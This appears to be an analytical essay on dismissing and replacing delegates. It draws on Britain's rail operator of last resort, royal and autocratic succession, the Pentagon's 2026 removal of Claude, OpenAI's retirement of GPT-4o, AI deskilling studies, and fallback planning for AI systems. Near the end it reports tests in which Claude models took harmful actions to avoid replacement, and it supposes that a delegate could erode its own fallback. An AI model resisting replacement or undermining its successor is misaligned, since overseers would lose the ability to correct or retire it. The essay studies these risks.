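From the mid-1990s, private companies ran most of Britain's passenger trains under contracts called franchises, usually for seven to ten years. The companies leased their trains, and another organisation, now Network Rail, ran the tracks. The Railways Act 1993 requires the transport secretary to keep services going if a franchise fails. If no private company can take over, the government runs the trains itself as the operator of last resort.

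The National Audit Office's *The InterCity East Coast Passenger Rail Franchise* (2011) examines how this worked on the line from London to Scotland. National Express won the franchise in 2007 by offering to pay the government £1.4 billion over seven and a half years. A recession followed. The Department for Transport, which reviewed the company's finances every month, had concerns by June 2008 and rated the franchise at high risk of failure in January 2009. In February the company asked for easier terms.

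The department refused because five of the other fifteen operators were also at high risk and would have asked for the same. The auditors estimated that helping those five would have cost taxpayers between £200 million and £450 million. They also noted that an operator already running the trains often has the stronger bargaining position. A credible replacement reduces this advantage, because the government can refuse without risking interrupting the service.

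The government had written guidance on ending a franchise, some shell companies, and officials who knew the industry, and it hired consultants for the rest. It did not have a second railway company waiting with its own drivers and trains. The department started planning for a takeover in June 2009 and in July announced a new public company, Directly Operated Railways, run by rail professionals. That company took over the service on 13 November without a break.

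Even with this preparation, the change took about five months, partly because the government could not legally remove National Express until the company breached its contract, which it did in October. National Express kept running the trains in the meantime, whereas a board can rarely expect a chief executive it has decided to dismiss to keep doing the job.

### What the takeover cost and how the trains ran

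The department expected to spend about £15 million on ending the franchise, setting up the public company and finding another private operator. The first two accounted for £5.6 million. National Express had provided a £31 million bond for this purpose, so it paid more than the full cost of its replacement. The government still expected to receive £330–380 million less from the line by the end of 2012 than National Express had promised, but the auditors blamed the recession for that.

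National Express had offered £150 million to leave without being officially in default. The department refused and removed the company for breach of contract, which cost National Express about £120 million. The government therefore gave up about £30 million to show other operators that they could not easily buy their way out. According to the National Audit Office, three other operators might have gained by abandoning their contracts, at a cost to taxpayers of £140–280 million. None of the struggling operators asked for a similar exit.

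This fits the idea that a ready replacement makes a threat of removal credible, though the other operators may have had other reasons to stay, such as protecting their reputations. Public Finance's *MPs slam DfT over East Coast rail franchise failure* (2011) reports that the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee supported the takeover but thought the department had weakened its own warning by promising National Express that the failure would not count against the company in future bids. The warning did not deter every later operator, since another private operator gave up the same line early in 2018.

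According to UK Parliament's *MPs report on InterCity East Coast passenger rail franchise* (2011), the committee thought the department had not checked National Express's bid carefully enough when choosing the original operator. The auditors, however, thought it was reasonable for the department not to test the bid against a severe recession, given the forecasts at the time and the contract's protections.

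East Coast trains kept running after the public company took over, and cancellations did not increase, but punctuality fell. In the year before the takeover, 89% of trains arrived within ten minutes of schedule. By early 2011 the figure was 83.7%, against just under 88% for long-distance operators as a whole. Infrastructure problems caused most of the delays, but delays caused by the new operator also rose by about 60% per mile travelled. The auditors could not explain this rise, though the operator still caused fewer delays than other long-distance companies.

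### From last resort to permanent owner

East Coast returned to private operation in 2015 and to government operation in June 2018. Gisby (2022), in *Email from the Chief Executive, DfT OLR Holdings Ltd*, lists two more takeovers, of Northern in March 2020 and Southeastern in October 2021. The government also took over TransPennine Express in 2023. Southeastern's private operator had failed to declare more than £25 million of public money, and TransPennine's had cancelled large numbers of trains. A standing replacement therefore let ministers act on misconduct and poor service as well as financial failure.

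A journalist had told a committee of MPs that the public holding company could run only a limited number of services. Gisby, who ran the company, wrote in reply that it was ready however many operators failed. He had an obvious reason to say so, and three takeovers spread over more than three years could not test the claim. A recession could make several operators fail at once, as almost happened in 2009.

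The government has since started to bring all the operators it contracts with into public ownership, under an act of 2024. In June 2026 a minister stated that nine of the 14 were publicly owned, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Great Western Railway is due to transfer on 13 December. The holding company, now called DfT Operator, took over four operators in the year to March 2026 and a fifth in May, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). Its own staff grew from 62 to more than 300, including 182 civil servants who moved from the department. The company can clearly expand quickly, but ministers scheduled these transfers months ahead, so they are weak evidence that it could have handled several sudden failures in 2022.

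The four operators that were public throughout the year needed £64 million less subsidy than the year before. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Transport* (2026) estimates that public ownership will eventually save up to £110–150 million a year in fees to private owners.

The evidence on service is mixed. According to a January 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2026), every operator, public or private, had missed at least one performance target since April 2025, but the public ones were more reliable. A 2025 press analysis, *Nationalisation isn’t making the trains run on time, data shows*, found no improvement in punctuality. Both comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of ownership, because the set of public operators keeps changing. Ministers first took over companies in trouble, which made public operators look worse as a group, until the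 addition in 2025 of c2c and Greater Anglia, two of the most punctual operators in the country, made the group look better.

The holding company will merge into a new public body, Great British Railways, in 2027. Ministers will still be able to replace its managers, but the operator of last resort will have become the normal operator, so they will no longer have a separate organisation ready to take over if it fails.

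### Whether a known heir endangers a ruler

Kokkonen and Sundell tested the crown-prince problem, the danger that an heir poses to a ruler, on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic opponents forced them out or murdered them, or if they died in a civil war.

| Who inherited the throne | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
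|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eldest son (primogeniture) | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Whoever the elite elected or the monarch selected | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| The next brother (agnatic seniority) | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

As the theory predicts, monarchs were safest where the heir was usually much younger. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler was safer with no clear successor than with one of similar age. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were also about four times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. This seems to support their conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because anyone who overthrows a king can also keep the king's son off the throne.

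Perhaps only kings who were already strong could introduce primogeniture. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared monarchs within each of the twelve states that changed their succession rule. The risk of being deposed was still 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. This comparison rules out lasting differences between states as the explanation, but a state could have changed its rule while its kings were becoming stronger for other reasons.

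Primogeniture provided this security, but it could also put a child or a fool on the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell find that it at first made monarchs more likely to lose their thrones to foreign enemies, and became an advantage only after two or three centuries. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, which summarises a later book on 27 monarchies, notes that election and inheritance by brothers produced adult rulers who were readier for battle.

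Frantz and Stein's *Countering Coups* (2017) also reports that modern dictators face fewer coup attempts where succession rules exist, because ambitious members of the elite have more to gain by waiting. One of the methods used is meant to isolate differences in succession rules that were not caused by the risk of a coup.

The successor's own power also matters. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, finds that African autocracies whose constitutions name the vice president as successor are more likely to transfer power peacefully. A vice president has money and allies to deter rivals, while naming someone without a power base does little good. According to African Law Matters' *Cameroon's New Vice Presidency*, an April 2026 amendment has Cameroon's vice president take over if the president dies, resigns or becomes permanently incapable. But the president appoints and can dismiss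 the vice president, who may therefore never build enough support to hold on to the presidency.

In *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, Sharman (2023) challenges the view that successors make rulers safer. Sharman estimated coup risk for 2,400 country-years in 103 countries and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice president when the risk was high. Rulers may therefore name successors because they are already safe, which would make successors look more protective than they are.

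Sharman adds that naming one successor disappoints everyone else who hoped for the job. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe lost power in 2017 after it became clear that he wanted his wife to succeed him. For decades, Mexico's presidents avoided this problem by choosing their successors from the cabinet but keeping three or four ministers in contention until the last moment.

A known successor can make a ruler safer or less safe. The danger seems smallest when the heir has little to lose by waiting and the ruler is already strong, but the studies of modern autocracies cannot yet show how much of the ruler's safety is due to the heir.

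### What carries over to company boards

A board that will not dismiss its chief executive until it has chosen a permanent successor imposes a constructive vote of no confidence on itself. Allegro's directors did this for some weeks in 2012. Under this rule, if five of nine directors want the chief executive out but split three to two over the successor, the chief executive stays. Unlike the Bundestag, a board can appoint an interim chief executive and choose a permanent one later.

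The operator of last resort works in much the same way, because it let ministers remove a private operator before agreeing on the next private one. But a train operator is easier to replace than a chief executive, because its contract sets out the timetable and the drivers and station staff mostly stay when the owner changes. Much of a chief executive's work is judgement and personal relationships, as it was at Nvidia, and written guidance cannot transfer those.

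One public holding company also served as the standby for more than a dozen operators, which spread the cost. Keeping an experienced outsider on call would be expensive for a single company, which has only one top post to cover, but a private-equity firm that owns 20 companies could do so more cheaply.

Companies also tend to bear the cost of removing a leader themselves. National Express had to post a bond before it ran any trains, whereas a dismissed chief executive often leaves with severance pay. Pay that a chief executive forfeits if dismissed for poor results would be closer to the bond. It would reduce the cost to the company, but it would also give the chief executive a stronger reason to fight the decision and to discourage possible successors.

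The research on rulers is harder to apply to companies, because it measures how safe the ruler is, and shareholders do not want a poor chief executive to be safe. The heir's age also matters less in a company, because a young executive who is tired of waiting can leave to run another one, an option princes rarely had.

Meng's finding about power bases probably does carry over. At OpenAI, Mira Murati had the title of interim chief executive but no group of employees who wanted her instead of Sam Altman. Sharman's warning applies as well. Chief executives confident of keeping their jobs may be the most willing to let a strong deputy emerge. A company with an obvious heir may therefore rarely dismiss its leader, even if an heir would make dismissal easier.

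## What happened when organisations tried to replace an AI they relied on

In 2026 the American military removed an AI model that many of its staff used every day. Six months before the order to remove it, OpenAI had withdrawn a chatbot model that some of its customers refused to give up. The AI systems in both cases were tools or advisers with little authority of their own, and none resisted replacement. The cases are therefore evidence about dependence on AI, but they cannot show what would happen if an AI delegate opposed its own removal.

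### The order to remove Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to most uses but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department replied that no supplier should hold a veto over military operations, and when its deadline passed, the government ordered the removal of Anthropic's products.

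The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months. Just over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for at most six months, to allow "a seamless transition". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), in early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, which put the deadline at the start of September.

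Some civilian agencies acted within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department announced it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". These agencies could switch Claude off before they knew what depended on it, presumably because their work could wait or carry on without it. The Pentagon's longer deadline implies that the White House did not expect it to be able to do the same.

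### Minutes to swap the model, months to replace it

Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on those networks within hours of the blacklisting. The Pentagon therefore had the equivalent of a named successor who had not yet started work. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, but he had also threatened to use emergency powers to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. That threat would have had little point if a rival could have taken over at once.

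The technical swap was the easy part. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosts Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes. Three other jobs take far longer:

- Security officials have to approve the replacement. One contractor told Air Force Times in March that recertifying systems built on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said 12 to 18 months where a new system replaces an existing one.
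- Developers have to rebuild what they attached to the old model. Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir expected to have to rebuild parts of the software.
- Users have to learn how the new model fails. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would go on checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

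These attachments had formed even though Claude didn't have much authority. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than to an independent agent, and it had no connection to weapons. Replacing an AI delegate that made decisions itself would probably require more rebuilding.

### Users who expected Claude to return

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. Staff and contractors told Air Force Times that Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". In some cases staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel.

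Some of the delay was deliberate. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly in the hope that the dispute would be settled before the six months were up, and contractors were considering removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. If staff doubt that a removal will last, they have less reason to invest in the successor, which makes the removal harder to sustain. A board that dismisses a popular founder faces the same difficulty.

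The complaints came from anonymous users and from contractors who had put work into Claude, so they may exaggerate its advantages. One senior official acknowledged developers' frustration but thought they should not have relied on a single tool.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures later that month. The government then removed the label and cleared employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second law. Its main reason was that it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation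 Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So for most of the phase-out, only one of the two bans was in force.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also noted that a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, had written to Anthropic that "we are very close here". Her judgment left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, so it did not stop the removal of Claude.

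The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" (*Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Bloomberg Government).

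The two courts partly addressed different fears. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found undisputed evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. That evidence doesn't settle whether Claude might refuse a task because of its training, which would require no action by Anthropic at the time. The only refusal the California judgment describes in detail happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

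Anthropic also argued that its two limits reflected what Claude could do reliably. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael said the military could not trust a company that had turned hostile in the press during negotiations.

### Whether the Pentagon finished the job

In June, three months into the phase-out, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It did not finish the replacement by the September deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). By 5 October the Pentagon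 had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC story reprinted by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

The whole removal took just over seven months, about a month longer than planned. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, while Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) notes that nobody has officially explained it. Reluctant users and the California injunction could also have slowed the work. Still, seven months is much less than the 12 to 18 Saunders had suggested. Officials may have hurried the approvals, or putting a new model into an approved system may need less checking than replacing the system.

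Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He had a strong incentive to present his own policy as a success, but rival models had also improved since March, so users' early complaints may no longer have applied. Another official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Most of that gap probably reflects restrictions on the government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, rather than a difference between models.

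Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon has since moved to several suppliers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) described a rehearing as likely. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon is without Claude and the legality of the ban is still in dispute. A win could reopen military work to Anthropic, but would probably not oblige the Pentagon to take Claude back.

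The government decided to remove Claude even though it had no approved replacement, just as many boards dismiss a chief executive with only an interim to appoint. The lack of a replacement determined how long the removal took. The Pentagon could take seven months because Claude kept working in the meantime, and sources told Air Force Times that the military was still using it during its conflict with Iran after the blacklisting. National Express similarly kept running East Coast trains until the public company was ready. If the Pentagon had believed that Claude was dangerous to use for even one more day, it would have had to choose between accepting that danger and doing without the system.

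### A successor that users rejected

OpenAI had a successor ready when it withdrew GPT-4o, which had for some time been the standard model in its ChatGPT app. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the app. Many users objected. Some had built their working routines around the old model, and others missed its warmth and wrote as though they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman promised to restore it for paying customers, and he later said it was a mistake to suddenly remove a model that people depended on in their work.

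GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on most tests, so a lack of ability does not explain why users objected to the replacement. Some may have been rejecting a broken product, though, because for part of the first day a fault in the software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each request made the new model seem worse than it was. OpenAI had misjudged how much people would mind the change, as it had with Altman's removal in 2023.

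OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how many people were attached to it, because only paying customers could use it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

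During the six months when both models were available, most users had time to switch, and OpenAI made its newer models warmer. By then OpenAI also had stronger reasons to replace GPT-4o, because families had sued it, alleging that the model had contributed to their relatives' suicides. Comparing the two attempts therefore does not isolate the effect of a longer handover.

As customers, GPT-4o's users could only complain to OpenAI or leave, but that was enough to make the company reverse its first withdrawal of the model. Much of their loyalty came from the model's manner, which OpenAI had shaped partly by training on users' feedback. Training an AI to please its users can therefore make it harder to replace, even if the AI has no aim of its own to stay.

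### Whether people can take the work back

The Pentagon staff who returned to Excel could still do the work by hand, though slowly. People who have relied on an AI for longer may have lost some of the skill they would need to do that.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot polyps. Doctors then used the AI on some dates but not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

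| Examinations | Patients | Share in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection of adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

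The study did not randomly assign which doctors had experience of AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Trials usually find that such tools increase detection, yet doctors using the AI in this study found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. Either their own performance had dropped so far that the AI could not make up for it, or something unrelated to skill, such as workload or the mix of patients, had lowered detection both with and without the AI.

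Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over many years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive on the days without the AI, and their attention could recover quickly if the AI were removed for good. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by testing the doctors again after several months of unaided work, but their data end after three months.

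If the effect is real, it could mislead a hospital that is deciding whether to keep its AI. Switching the AI off would appear to lower detection from 25.3% to 22.4%, so the hospital would conclude that it needed the AI, even though its doctors had found more adenomas before they used it. Shleifer and Vishny's entrenched manager benefits similarly by making the company worth less under anyone else.

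Experiments give firmer evidence about cause, but most study people who are still learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students and gave some of them a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm.

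Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, developers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant had not made them significantly faster. Developers who asked it for explanations tended to score better than those who let it write the code, but the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

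Both experiments are relevant to who could replace an AI later. At first, an organisation can rely on staff who learned the work before the AI arrived. If newcomers learn less because the AI does the work for them, the group that can do the work without it will shrink as people retire, even if none of its members forgets anything. Neither experiment shows that trained people lose skills, and a quiz on the same day cannot show how large the gap in learning would be after a year of work.

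## What would have to stand ready before an AI delegate could be dismissed

People dismiss an AI delegate by stopping it, so that it no longer decides or acts, and replacing it, so that someone or something else does its work. Most public promises to keep AI under human control concern only stopping it.

### Stopping without replacing

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat AI models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence. He thinks an authorised person should always be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task" (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He also wants the controls on what a model can do to be outside the model.

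A month earlier, Microsoft had published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, which is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

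Neither statement covers people who are able to stop a model but depend on it too much to do so. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down. By that definition, a hospital with a working off switch but no staff left who can process drug orders themselves has not lost control, even though it would probably leave the model running.

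Even where the work can wait, as it could at the civilian agencies that blocked Claude within hours, stopping a delegate in the middle of a task can leave a batch of payments half sent. Someone has to be able to find out what the delegate had already done.

### What the fallback consists of

To set up a standing fallback, an organisation first needs to list the work that cannot wait, and decide the longest delay and the lowest standard it would accept for each item. Much of a delegate's work can probably wait a few days, which makes a fallback practical. The list goes out of date because other people adjust to the delegate's speed. For example, if an AI reorders a hospital's medicines every night, the hospital may stop keeping a week's supply, which makes reordering urgent when it wasn't before.

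The organisation also needs another system that has already passed its security and legal checks and receives current data. The Pentagon could install a rival model in minutes but took seven months to finish replacing Claude.

Some people have to keep doing the delegate's work, since being on an emergency list is little evidence that a person can still do it. They also have to be free to take over. Jennifer Tejada's doubt about emergency successors who already have day jobs applies to a claims officer who now works full time on something else.

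Whoever takes over will need to know which decisions are half finished and what the delegate has promised to whom. If the delegate is the only one who can find this out, it is in the same position as Shleifer and Vishny's secretary, whose files nobody else can follow. Constantin reports that Nadella wants every meaningful action by a model to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence". The Executive Brief's *Satya Nadella warns AI will hollow industries* describes his test of what he calls sovereignty, which is whether a company could change its model supplier without losing the knowledge it has built up. Microsoft rents out computing power for many suppliers' models, so it gains when customers avoid depending on one supplier, but the test is still a good one.

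Somebody must have the authority to stop the delegate, and this should preferably be separate from the authority to replace it. A duty manager could stop it at once on a reasonable suspicion, and a more senior group could decide within days whether to restore it. Duty managers will hesitate if they expect blame for a needless stop, much as directors hesitate to dissent alone, so an organisation could promise not to punish mistaken stops made in good faith. The senior group also needs to announce its decision clearly, or staff may hesitate to go along with the change, as some did at the Pentagon.

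Finally, the organisation has to practise. How long a drill must last depends on how quickly the fallback starts and how much it can handle.

### A worked example

A hypothetical welfare agency has authorised an AI delegate to decide benefit claims. Most claims can wait, but 3,000 a day come from people who need money urgently. If the agency stops the delegate without warning, its staff can decide 1,200 urgent claims a day. An older computer system can decide another 2,500, but takes two days to start.

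For those two days the agency falls behind by 1,800 claims a day, so the backlog reaches 3,600. From the third day it can decide 3,700 claims a day, 700 more than arrive. The backlog falls to 100 by the end of day seven and clears on day eight. If claims arrive evenly around the clock and the agency always takes the oldest first, nobody waits longer than about 29 hours.

Now suppose the staff get no practice and their capacity falls by 20% a year. This would happen if, for instance, 15% of them left each year without trained replacements and the rest became 6% slower.

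| Years without practice | Staff capacity a day | Total capacity from day three | Backlog after two days | Backlog clears | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 3,700 | 3,600 | Day 8 | 29 hours |
| 1 | 960 | 3,460 | 4,080 | Day 11 | 33 hours |
| 2 | 768 | 3,268 | 4,464 | Day 19 | 36 hours |
| 3 | 614 | 3,114 | 4,771 | Day 44 | 38 hours |
| 4 | 492 | 2,992 | 5,017 | Never | 40 hours and rising |

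After four years the total is about 2,990, slightly below the number of claims that arrive. The agency would keep running, but it would carry a backlog of about 5,000 claims for as long as it had no delegate, and any busy week would add to the backlog permanently.

The time to clear the backlog depends on the small surplus of capacity over 3,000, which shrinks much faster than total capacity. Total capacity falls by only 19% over the four years, so a manager who looked at that figure alone might not worry. If the agency had set a maximum wait of 36 hours, its fallback would already fail in the third year.

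Other changes could make the fallback fail sooner. If urgent claims also increased by 5% a year, the fallback could no longer keep up after two years. If one decision in twenty came back because it was wrong, the agency would have nearly 3,160 claims a day to decide, which is more than it could manage after three years. Capacity figures should therefore count only decisions that meet the minimum standard.

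The cheapest remedy is probably to keep the older system running all the time. This removes the start-up delay, so no backlog forms as long as total capacity stays above 3,000 claims a day, which requires the staff to decide only 500. Letting the delegate work for two more days while the older system starts would have the same effect, but the agency can do this only if it trusts the delegate for that long.

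It is unclear how much practice would keep staff capacity above 500. Giving each claims officer one day in ten on real claims may not be enough, because the Polish doctors also worked without AI on some dates and their unaided detection still fell.

The agency would learn very little from a one-day drill, since the backlog grows for the first two days even when the fallback is sound and would start to shrink only on the third. But a three-day drill would make thousands of people wait for urgent money. The agency could instead start the older system first and then stop the delegate for a day. This would test the older system's capacity without the start-up delay, which the agency could time separately.

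### Why the fallback must be separate from the delegate

A fallback has to work on the day the delegate fails, which is a stricter requirement than working on most days. Suppose the delegate has a 2% chance of a serious fault in a given year, and the older system has a 5% chance of being unusable when the agency needs it. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 1,000. If both use the same underlying model, and half of the delegate's faults also make the older system unusable, the chance is about 1 in 100. Testing each system separately could miss this difference.

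Some faults that the delegate shares with its possible replacements are harder to spot. Engineers may have tuned the older system on the delegate's past decisions, and new staff may have learned the work by watching the delegate. In either case, the replacement would repeat the delegate's mistakes. The older system and the delegate may also draw on the same database or run in the same data centre. One of Nadella's principles is that an important outcome should not depend on one model alone, and that no model should check its own work.

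An independent standby costs money, because the organisation pays for a second supplier and for a system that may be much worse than the delegate. Several organisations could share a standby, as Britain's train operators did with the operator of last resort. But if they all used the same delegate and found a fault in it, they would all need the standby at the same time.

The delegate should not maintain its own fallback either. An AI that writes the older system's software, schedules the staff's practice and marks the drills could weaken its replacement even if it had no wish to survive. If the agency asked it to cut costs, it would find an old system that nobody uses and staff rehearsing work that it does better. Scrapping both would save money, so it might recommend doing that.

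Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* describes tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement by a newer version and had no other way to object. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but misbehaved when the testers left it no ethical option. Tests built this way are weak evidence of how a delegate would behave at work. Still, it would be careless to let the delegate decide how much to spend on its own replacement, since a board would not give a chief executive that power over a possible successor.

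The delegate could still help, for example by writing instructions for the staff. Someone else would have to check that the staff can follow them without the delegate.

### What laws and developers already require

European banks and insurers already have to prepare for the loss of important computer services. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and its *Article 28 General principles* (2022) requires firms to have an exit strategy for any outside service that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to leave the contract without disrupting their business or harming their customers. They have to identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and test the plan sufficiently. They must also keep a register of all such contracts, which amounts to part of the list of dependencies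 that American agencies had to draw up in a hurry.

The law does not mention AI in these provisions, but it defines computer services broadly enough that a bank renting a model for an essential task would probably have to comply. The article on suppliers would not cover a model the bank built and ran itself.

DORA sets no single deadline for an exit. The practical test, according to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, is whether a firm can end or move a service without interrupting the business function more than it can bear. The trade site adds that many firms' preparations don't show that they can do this, partly because lawyers finish the contract and leave the operations staff with an unworkable timetable.

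DORA provides better for an orderly handover than for a sudden stop. Its preamble calls for transition periods in which the old supplier keeps providing the service, as National Express and Anthropic both did. A bank that no longer trusted its AI at all could not use such a period and would have to rely on its contingency measures, which the article requires but does not describe.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system, but it treats replacement as optional. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to override its output, decide not to use it, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Under *Article 15*, developers may make a system robust through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

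A factory robot is in a safe state when it stops, but when the welfare agency's delegate stops, 3,000 people a day wait for urgent money. The text of Article 14 does not settle whether such a system must have a fallback. A regulator could reasonably argue that it must, because the system has no safe state unless something else takes over.

These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for many high-risk systems, including those that decide on essential public benefits, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. From December 2027, then, the agency will need a way to stop its delegate, but neither law clearly obliges it to keep anyone who could do the delegate's work.

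Developers' promises to preserve old models might seem to fill part of the gap, since last year's model is an obvious stand-in for this year's. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model again. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the pledge went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

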